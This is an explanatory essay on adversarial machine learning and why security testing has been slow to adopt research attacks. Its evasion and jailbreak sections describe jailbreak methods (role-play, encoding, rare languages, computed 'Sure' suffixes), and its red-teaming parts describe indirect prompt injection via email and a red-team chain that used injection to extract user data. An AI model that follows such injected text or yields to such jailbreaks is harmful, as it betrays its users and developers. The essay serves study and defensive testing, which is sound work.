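# From adversarial machine learning research to practical security testing

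## Attacks on machine learning and how security testers work

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, so engineers do not write the system's rules by hand. The finished model then sorts email, checks faces or answers questions. Attackers can tamper with the training examples or look for inputs on which the learned rule fails.

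Research on attacking machine learning predates the current interest in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early work to 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. It puts the number of papers published from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,000. Security practice has moved much more slowly. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) compared 2,300 papers from six years of research with a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. The survey predates ChatGPT and can't tell us the present rate, but it shows how far practice lagged behind research at the time. Below, "uptake" means the movement of an attack method from research into routine security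 testing.

### The attack families

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Spam filters were an early target, and face checks are a lucrative one. Vassilev and colleagues recount that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state benefit offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else.

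In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns to make mistakes. Around 2016, several groups sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through. The method is well suited to attacking systems that keep retraining on whatever the public sends them.

In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to, say, a paid online prediction service and uses the answers to build a model that behaves much like the original. Attackers often want the copy so that they can inspect it freely and plan further attacks. Training data extraction targets the private examples used to train a model. For example, a language model may complete a well-chosen opening phrase with a real person's phone number. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, an outsider can learn a person's diagnosis just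 by establishing that their record was in the training set.

The remaining two families belong to language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the everyday target is a public chatbot. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model processes, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the standard case: a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises the inbox, and concealed text in the message directs the assistant to show a malicious link. The victim here is the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The weakness comes from the design of these models, which take instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection,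 the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. (They also use "prompt injection" for some attacks that a user types in directly, and call the hidden kind "indirect".)

### Evasion as a search problem

Evasion has the cleanest mathematics of the six, and much of the research grew out of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as a maximisation. With a limit on the change to each feature, it reads:

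$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, or measurements of a file), $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adds a change $\delta$ to the input to make the loss as high as possible, without changing any single feature by more than $\varepsilon$. Training uses the same loss, but the developer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to lower it.

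The limit $\varepsilon$ stands in for "a person would not notice" or "the input still means the same thing". This approximation is tolerable for images, though Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of similarity.

To see how the search works, suppose a small detector multiplies three features of a file by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results, and reports "malicious" when the total is above zero. A malicious file has the feature values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, so its score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.5. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker decreases the two features with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.1.

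| Feature | Weight | Before | After | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Total score | | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The score falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the verdict changes to "harmless". The largest possible fall within the limit is always $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, so no other change can lower the score further.

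Random changes are far less effective. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, only the one in the table changes the verdict. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that the effects of random noise cancel out on average, while a deliberate attack makes all the small effects add up in the same direction. With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of features even when $\varepsilon$ does not. In the example, the average size is 2. If the detector had a thousand features with the same average, an attacker could lower the score by the same 0.6 by moving each feature by only 0.0003.

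Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by changing every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is noticeable, but they point out that the images are nearly pure black and white and that people still read them without difficulty.

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input it behaves roughly as if it were. The gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature, plays the part of the weights, and the same backpropagation algorithm that trains the network computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of each entry:

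$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a panda that an image network labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Attacks that use derivatives in this way are called gradient-based attacks. Stronger versions take many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted range, move the input back to the nearest point inside it. A network's loss has many separate peaks, so where the search starts can affect which one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that almost all the peaks it reached were of similar height. They acknowledge that an isolated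 higher peak may exist, but in practice an attacker who has the gradients does not depend on a lucky start.

### When the attacker sees only outputs, and when the input is text

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. Few outsiders have that knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. They consider black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, the more practical assumption. Many cases fall in between. For example, an attacker may know a model's design but not its parameters.

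If a black-box system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by experiment. Raising the first feature of the toy detector by 0.01 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.52, so that feature's weight must be 2. Four queries, one for the starting point and one for each of the three features, are enough to estimate the whole gradient. But a modest colour image holds about 150,000 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take about as many queries, which is slow and easy for the owner to spot. Much of the research has therefore gone into reducing the number of queries, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000.

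Some systems return only a label. The attacker can then start from an input that already gets the desired label and move it bit by bit towards the original input, keeping only the steps that preserve the label, until it lies just across the decision boundary. To avoid most of the querying, the attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack it with full white-box access, and try the result on the real target. This works because attacks built on one model tend to work on another, a property called transferability. Researchers used such a substitute to evade the security company Proofpoint's email protection.

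Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. A pixel can go from 0.40 to 0.41, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "approve" to "reject", and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Gradients can still suggest promising replacements, but the attacker then has to test actual words or word fragments. One common attack on chatbots searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply with an agreement such as "Sure", on the theory that it will then go on to comply. Attackers can run that search on a model whose parameters are public and then try the string on a closed one.

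Many jailbreaks involve no calculation. People ask the model to play a role, encode the request, or translate it into a language that the model understands but that is rare in its refusal training. Other jailbreaks automate the trial and error by having one language model propose attempts and another judge whether the target's answers count as successes. This needs only query access. An attack on the detector succeeds if the verdict flips, but success against a chatbot depends on a judgment about whether its text is really the forbidden content. Measurements of the attack's success are only as reliable as that judgment. The part of a testing tool that makes it is called the scorer.

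### How security testers work

Security testers developed their methods on ordinary software. In a penetration test, specialists spend days or weeks trying to break into an agreed system and report each weakness with the steps to reproduce it. A red team acts as a particular attacker, with the owner's permission, and pursues that attacker's goal through whichever part of the system is weakest. A scanner is a program that runs a fixed set of tests with one command. Developers rerun a regression test after every change to check that a fault they fixed has not come back.

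*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a conventional red-team exercise works. The team and the system's owner first agree formal rules of engagement. The team then scans for ways in, analyses the weaknesses it finds, exploits them, and follows set procedures for reporting faults to whoever must fix them. AI red teaming developed largely separately. The paper draws on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the 69 mentioned a team exploiting an AI component, while all of the 99 did. The AI papers reported no preparatory stage, scanning or vulnerability analysis. Papers are an imperfect record of what working teams do, but such a clean split suggests that the two groups rarely worked together.

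In AI, the term now often covers any structured search for bad behaviour, including behaviour that no attacker provoked. Microsoft's AI red team was formed in 2018 and had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that it imitates ordinary users as well as hostile ones. For each case, the team records the system, the actor it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the email example, the actor is the scammer, the technique is prompt injection, the weakness is that the model separates instructions from data poorly, and the impact might be stolen files or malware on the victim's computer. A product manager can see from this record what harm the weakness could cause, which an error rate on a research dataset does not show.

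Testers do not usually invent their attacks. Somebody finds a flaw in one version of a web server, somebody else writes code that exploits it, and the code goes into a shared library. A tester who finds that version on a client's network enters the server's address and runs the exploit, perhaps without having read the original analysis. This division of labour works because thousands of organisations run identical copies of the software.

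Machine learning fits the pattern only partly. The change in the table above (down, up, down) may not affect a detector with different weights. Testers can reuse the procedure for finding the change, but they have to run it again on each model, with whatever access the owner grants. Attacks sometimes transfer between models, which reduces this difference but does not remove it. A handwritten jailbreak comes closest to an exploit that testers can reuse unchanged.

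### The stages from paper to retest

An attack that makes it from research into security testing passes through seven stages: paper, code, tool module, test, finding, fix and retest. The fast gradient sign method passed through the early stages quickly. It appeared in 2014 as a one-line formula, and by 2016 it was a library function that a programmer could run without deriving anything. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents the function in a few lines. The user sets $\varepsilon$, can choose to keep the result within the range of valid inputs, and gets the altered input back.

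Besides a function that runs the attack, the tester needs access to the system, inputs whose correct labels are known, and a value of $\varepsilon$ that is meaningful for the product. A successful attack becomes a finding once someone has written down who could carry it out and what harm would follow. Other people usually make the fix. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. They might retrain the model on attacked inputs (adversarial training) or change the software around it. A retrained model has new gradients, so replaying the old input proves little and the tester has to run the search again, a complication that conventional testers seldom face.

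The attack can stop at any of these points. A paper may come without code, or with code that runs only on the dataset used in the paper. A module that needs gradients can't be used when the client provides only a web interface, and a finding may go unaddressed because no team owns the model. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, so some findings reach a team that can't fix them. If a team ships a fix but nobody repeats the search, the fix may have blocked only the input in the report.

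## Why published attacks often do not fit deployed systems

The toy detector in the previous section was easy to beat because the attacker knew its weights, could set every feature to any value within the limit, and only had to change the verdict. Many papers give their attackers the same advantages. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the standard test in the field, in which researchers alter the examples in a test set and count how many the model still gets right. It says nobody has made clear how the result applies to deployed vision systems or to models outside vision. A security tester has to show that a plausible attacker could damage a particular product, and that attacker tends to lack some of these advantages.

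In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers mostly beat machine learning with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the attacks studied in research. It is a position paper by six authors from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. It grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

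### Access to gradients

A gradient-based attack usually needs full access to the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial AI systems do not give outsiders that access. Network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in, are hard to attack this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider has neither the gradients nor any intended way to query the detector. The detector's features also depend on one another. If three of them are the number of packets, the number of bytes and the average packet size, changing the average means changing at least one of the other two, but the fast gradient sign method would change all three separately.

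Sometimes an attacker has no usable gradient. In phishing detection, ordinary code converts a web page into numbers, such as its link count, before the model processes it. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for not using gradients against phishing detectors, since the conversion may not be differentiable.

Deployed models also change. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that Google retrained its browser phishing filter every day on samples from the preceding three months. An attacker who learns the model's weights may therefore be working with outdated ones within days. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of attacks on intrusion detectors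 for leaving out such changes.

Attackers can sometimes get a copy of the deployed model. A phishing filter inside a browser runs on the user's machine, so anyone who installs the browser can inspect the model. A company may also publish a model that it uses in its own products, as Google did with Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Gmail was running the same parameters that anyone could download. Whether an attacker can compute gradients seems to depend less on the kind of model than on where it runs and whether it has been published.

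### How many queries the attacker gets

Without gradients, the attacker has to learn from the system's outputs. Research has shown that this can take few queries. Montaruli and colleagues designed 14 new ways to edit a phishing page's code without changing how the page looks or works. A search program tries sequences of these edits, guided by the detector's confidence that the page is phishing. Thirty queries were enough to evade the research detectors they tested.

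Thirty queries would attract little attention, but each one has to return a confidence score. Lei and colleagues reviewed a list of academic and industrial phishing tools and found only one, Google's filter, that was publicly accessible and returned scores. They also assumed that the attacker can send unlimited queries, arguing that a limit would interfere with ordinary use. This is reasonable for a filter inside a browser, which an attacker can query on a private machine for weeks unnoticed, but much less so for a model on a company's server. Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk that urged researchers to attack real systems, lists limited queries and an unknown image-processing pipeline among the distinguishing features of content filters. For malware detectors, the first feature he lists is that the attacker gets almost no queries.

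Some systems, which Apruzzese and colleagues call invisible, give the attacker no recognisable response. A spammer, for example, may not know that a model exists, or whether it had anything to do with a message not arriving. Facebook's spam detection combines the results of several stages and does not respond immediately. The feature-by-feature search in the previous section works only if the attacker can tell which change moved the score, which is very hard when the outcome is late and ambiguous.

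### Changes that leave the attack working

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) identifies three unrealistic assumptions behind most work on defending detectors: that attackers change the features directly, that features vary continuously, and that a limit of the form $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ bounds the change. These assumptions hold reasonably well for image pixels but fail for most of what security products inspect.

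One feature in a set that Montaruli and colleagues analyse is based on the proportion of a page's links, images and similar elements that point to other websites. A proportion below 0.15 sets the feature to −1 ("probably harmless"), one above 0.30 sets it to +1 ("probably phishing"), and anything in between sets it to 0. If a phishing page has ten such elements and six point elsewhere, the proportion is 0.6 and the feature is +1. A gradient-based attack might try to lower the feature by 0.1, but no page can have the value 0.9. To reach −1, the attacker would have to add 31 elements that point inside the site, which brings the proportion to 6/41, just under 0.15. If those elements are clickable links, they also raise another feature in the set, which treats internal links as suspicious.

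Side effects like this may explain an odd result that Montaruli and colleagues mention, in which simple edits made pages look more malicious to some detectors. The edits came from *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), which compared changes to web pages with direct changes to features, the numbers inside the detector. According to their summary, *SpacePhish Description and Resources*, easy edits to pages caused small but statistically significant losses in detection. Direct changes to the features did more damage, but an attacker who can make them has already broken into the detector and has more useful options there.

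Malware altered to evade detection must still run, which limits what an attacker can change. Nasr and colleagues note that many file formats require fixed characters at the start, without which the operating system won't recognise the file, and many contain checksums or recorded lengths that must stay correct. They therefore let the attack change only bytes that a program ignores, such as comments, names and metadata. Without this restriction, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files. With it, the attack had to change 13 bytes to reach the same success rate across seven common formats. The restriction made the attack harder but was far from enough to stop it, partly because most common formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning.

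An attacker modifying malware does not have to keep the perturbation within a limit $\varepsilon$, because nobody checks whether a program's bytes resemble the original. A file that still does its damage after 1,000 bytes have been changed is still malware. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless count the changed bytes to show how difficult the attack is, and therefore how vulnerable the model is, and to compare defences. But a paper that reports a very small perturbation may have solved a harder problem than the attacker faces while ignoring the requirement that the file still run.

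A phishing page has to both look right and work, whereas an altered image only has to look right and altered malware only has to work, according to Lei and colleagues. The page must also convince a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the four kinds of laboratory-made evasion fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People more easily spotted the fourth kind, which added typing errors, and the evasive pages that real criminals had made.

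People who know that a test is about phishing are probably more alert than normal. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested 126 participants without telling them this. Some of the phishing pages that evaded the detector fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. An evasion rate measured on the detector alone does not show this difference.

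### The model is one layer among several

A deployed model rarely decides alone. Suppose that an input has to pass three layers of defence and would pass them with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If the layers are independent, it passes all three with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09,$$

or 9% of the time. Now suppose that somebody publishes an attack that always beats the third layer. The paper can report a success rate of 100%, but the rate against the whole system is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 45%. An equally perfect attack on the first layer would raise the overall rate only from 9% to 10%. The same headline figure can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which layer the model occupies.

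Real layers often violate the independence assumption. The overall rate rises to its maximum of 20% if the inputs that fool the strictest layer also fool the other two, and it can fall to zero if each layer catches what the others miss. Even at 9% per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success, so the defender also needs a way to detect failed attempts.

Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers, as a case study. The upper layers stop bulk attacks, including repeated queries meant to learn about the system, and do not have to use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. They report that only a small portion of malicious actions gets past every layer, and that these take huge effort. This is the company's own view of its system (one co-author worked at Meta), and outsiders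 have no good way to check it. Still, it shows why an attack on a single neural network might not interest the people who run such a system.

One layer can also give attackers a way around another. Scanning every attachment with the most thorough detectors would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware. Classifiers, including Magika, then identify the file's type, and a scanner that specialises in that type examines it. An attacker who gets Magika to send a PDF to the scanner for Windows programs does not have to fool the PDF scanner. In the arithmetic above, a routing mistake therefore also changes the probability of passing the next layer. Nasr and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is common in security systems. A tester who examined only the PDF scanner would miss the weakness.

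Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attack that works on a model may produce no vulnerability in the product around it. They add that a tester who ignores the product's databases, input filters and cloud services will probably miss things that an attacker would use.

### What the attacker wants and what it costs

Criminals want passwords or money, and evading a model is at best a step towards getting them, so they are likely to take the easiest route. Nasr and colleagues, who are not sceptics about adversarial attacks, say the usual reason so few criminals have used gradients is that they are rarely the easiest method. Somebody who wants to fool an image classifier can try random pictures until one works, or change the brightness.

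Papers usually judge an attack's efficiency by how many queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field and used no attack algorithm. A phisher who needs to launch a campaign quickly might well prefer the third-place result.

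Including labor costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose, using invented prices, that a query costs one cent and an hour of a skilled person's time costs $50. If the careful team spent 40 hours and the fast team 10, the careful attack costs $2,003.20 and the fast one $506.08. Queries account for only $3.20 and $6.08 of those totals.

A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that finding a single adversarial example takes little effort, while building a tool that produces many different attacks, with no shared feature that defenders could recognise, takes much more. Research offers little help with such practical questions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although Facebook and other companies also rely on simpler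 models. Three gave a cost in money, for expenses such as computing, and none counted people's time.

The reviewers insist that the individual papers are sound, but they object to the overall picture. They attribute it partly to companies seldom opening their systems to researchers. Without access to a layered commercial detector, researchers will naturally study a single model, and they can still discover something true about that model.

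### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues first examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. Draganovic and colleagues explain that a commercial detector of this type compares each page with the websites of well-known brands. It classifies a page as phishing if the page closely resembles a brand's site but is not that site, classifies pages with little resemblance as harmless, and queues pages in between for human analysts.

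In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Their poster attributes most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They then looked closely at a small part of the remainder, 100 pages that appeared to be evasive. The phishers had cropped, masked, stretched or blurred the logos of the companies they imitated, or put patterns in the background. These tricks are decades old, and the researchers found no sign that the phishers had used gradients to design the pages.

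Later papers by some of the same authors sometimes count all 9,000 pages as phishing that the detector missed, but the original presentation says only that the detector was uncertain about them and that experts had to sort them. The difference affects what the sample can show, because it contains pages with scores close to the threshold. An optimised attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes might be among them, but one that continues until the detector scores the page as clearly harmless would never reach the analysts. A logo blurred with the help of an algorithm may also look much like one blurred by hand.

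"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" has a title much stronger than its evidence. One of its last slides includes the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)." The poster uses the legal term *probatio diabolica*, for a proof that is next to impossible to supply, and includes a call for research into forensic methods that could detect adversarial examples after the fact. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that phishers got uncertain verdicts from a modern commercial detector without sophisticated methods.

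*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent study with similar findings. Ji and colleagues collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, used them to test seven published detection methods, and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or the login form that a detector looks for. Others had imitated harmless logos or changed a logo's colour. One page had "facebook" in capital letters and another font. The phishers had probably never heard of most of these research detectors, so a page that got through was not necessarily an attack on that detector. Ji and colleagues also created adversarial logos that worked across several detectors, so this more sophisticated method was available to phishers, but they could get pages through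 without it.

Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion about generative AI. Across more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that "basic" techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They report this from experience, without counts or a controlled comparison. In two of their examples, gradients would have been of little use for most of the work. In the first, a model that accepted both pictures and text generally refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in writing, but often complied when they placed the same kind of instructions on top of an image. In the second, the team used manually written prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, used prompt injection to generate a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

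The team also reports that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the computed suffixes that have attracted so much research. It advises trying simple techniques first and attacking the whole system, since real adversaries are more likely to do so.

### Academic attacks that worked on real products

Several academic attacks have nonetheless beaten products with very large numbers of users, including the phishing filter that Google built into Chrome and that Firefox also used. Lei and colleagues inferred the filter's rules from data collected from legitimate and phishing websites, then altered phishing pages until they scored below its threshold. Every attempt succeeded, taking less than a second per page on average, and the attack also worked when they assumed no knowledge of the filter beyond the scores it returned. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also got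 past Bitdefender TrafficLight, a commercial product whose design they knew nothing about.

Google later added a neural network that scores a page by its appearance. Miao, Feng and colleagues beat that as well, this time with gradients, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels and enlarges it again before the network scores it. The researchers extracted the network from the memory of a running browser and rebuilt it, because its compact format could not compute gradients. They worked out which pixels to change in the tiny screenshot, then calculated a full-size page that would shrink to the altered image. The network caught all 135 real phishing pages in their test before the changes and none afterward.

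To succeed, the researchers had to overcome the mismatches one at a time. The model had no gradients, input processing would have erased a careless attack, and people still had to believe the page. Each obstacle took expert work to overcome. Chrome also checks addresses against a blacklist and runs the older filter, but a blacklist can't contain a page that nobody has reported yet, and Miao and colleagues say that an existing technique still got past the older filter.

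The attack on Gmail went further, since it tested the complete route from sender to recipient. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had Gmail's permission for the test. They changed a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF, and Gmail delivered it to their second account. The demonstration has limits. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they had to remove ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Without the ending, some computers would not open the file as a PDF, although Ubuntu, a version of Linux, did. An attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it.

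Keeping the parameters secret gave limited protection. Nasr and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Magika the same way as the original, starting from different random numbers, and used it to build attacks on a model they treated as unknown. With ten changed bytes, 35% of the files fooled the target, compared with 90% when they attacked it directly. When they trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose towards that of the direct attack. Transferability can therefore replace some of the access that the attacker lacks, but it requires training data and computing time, which add to the cost of the attack.

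Nasr and colleagues took their search method from research on language models. Zou and colleagues had developed it to find jailbreak suffixes, the computed strings described in the previous section, and had reported in 2023 that suffixes found on open models also worked on closed commercial chatbots. Nasr and colleagues only had to apply the method to the bytes of a file. Attack methods can evidently be adapted to very different products with modest changes, so testers have some reason to follow papers about systems unlike their own.

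All of these attackers were researchers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few cases of real attackers using gradient-based attacks to harm a production system. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using such attacks to evade an intrusion detector, relying on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Evidence would be hard to get. Someone who attacks a copy of the model on their own machine sends the defender nothing until the page or file is finished, and by then it looks harmless to the system that is supposed to report it.

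## Why organisations have been slow to test for these attacks

Before an organisation tests for an attack, a manager has to believe that the attack threatens the business, find someone who can carry it out, and take the money from something else. That is hard to justify when almost no one has caught a criminal using the published attacks. Since 2020, researchers have asked several hundred practitioners about this. Most of the samples are small or self-selected and the questions differ from study to study, so the answers are more useful for explaining the delay than for measuring it.

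### Who would ask for the test

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were occasionally the same person. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and all had fairly mature machine-learning projects, so they should have been among the best prepared for these attacks.

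The paper's introduction gives the number of organisations without suitable tools as 25 of 28. Its detailed results give 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer the question properly. Both figures are almost 90%, so this is probably the survey Anderson cited. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One analyst said the subject looked "futuristic" and was mainly worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

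Many security analysts also assumed that somebody else had done the testing. They expected popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Ten of the organisations rented models as a cloud service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. But even a bug-free library can produce a detector that a small change to the input can defeat, because the weakness is in the trained weights.

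When the interviewers asked which single attack would do the most damage, ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose evasion, the subject of much of the research. (The published counts total 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Siva Kumar and colleagues think people may have chosen poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. The free testing tools of the time were poorly suited to these concerns, and the paper lists extending them to model stealing and attacks on private training data as future work. Microsoft later presented its own tool, Counterfit, as a response to the survey.

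Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, reached 139 practitioners with an online questionnaire. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Their descriptions make the figure much less alarming:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An attack unrelated to machine learning, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
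| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the five attacks on machine learning were recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose. Excluding those two leaves three incidents among 139 people, or about 2%. In one of the three, people hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. The 2% figure is a poor estimate of the true rate, since a company that does not monitor its models would miss most attacks, but it is roughly what a manager would learn by asking around.

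About half of the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack made no sense for their product, or that nobody would bother. These can be good reasons, but five people had confused evasion with tampering with training data. Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack, a pattern in the training data that deletes the finished model. Respondents on the whole rated it below the real attacks, but some were highly concerned about it. A company that polls its staff to decide what to test will therefore get some answers based on misunderstandings.

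Respondents who had experienced a circumvention, or expected one, reported more protective measures, such as documentation and incident plans. Perhaps companies prepare only after they experience a circumvention or come to expect one. Alternatively, companies with more measures may notice more incidents.

### The split between machine-learning and security staff

Six respondents in the same survey agreed that evasion mattered but did not regard it as a security problem. One suggested that the model might have learned its training examples too closely. Whether evasion is seen as a model error or an attack affects who is expected to deal with it. Many data scientists have never had to think about attackers, and the security team may not know how the model works, so each group can reasonably believe that the problem belongs to the other. Of the 139 respondents, 82% said they knew machine learning,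 35% said they knew security, and only 17% said they knew both as well as adversarial machine learning.

The divide between security and data science appears in the title of a 2023 interview study by Mink and colleagues, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that Mink's team interviewed 21 people and identified lack of exposure to the attacks and the related tools as a key obstacle. Lack of training therefore seems to be part of the problem, since a data scientist who has never seen a model fail under attack has little reason to ask for a test.

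Kakkad and colleagues ran their own survey of 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about these attacks (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035, where p is the probability of a link at least this strong appearing by chance). The links with machine learning education and work experience were weaker (p = 0.101 and p = 0.056). The researchers conclude that a background in machine learning alone makes no difference, but 12 people are too few to show that. The security results are also shaky, because they report six such tests, and the usual correction for six tests would require p to be below about 0.008. Although the study appeared in February 2026, they recruited some participants through a 2023 conference, so it is also a poor guide to current attitudes.

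Its more practical findings are plausible. About two thirds of the professionals thought that security measures could affect a model's accuracy, which they rated as the most important technical factor. Many security testers practise in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into specially prepared systems. In a separate study of 15 students, nine had learned about attacks on websites through these contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way.

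### How many systems an outsider could attack

A company that believes nobody outside can reach its model can at least check whether this is true. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) worked out what access each of the six attacks that researchers study most requires. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners whether a third party had that access to their system.

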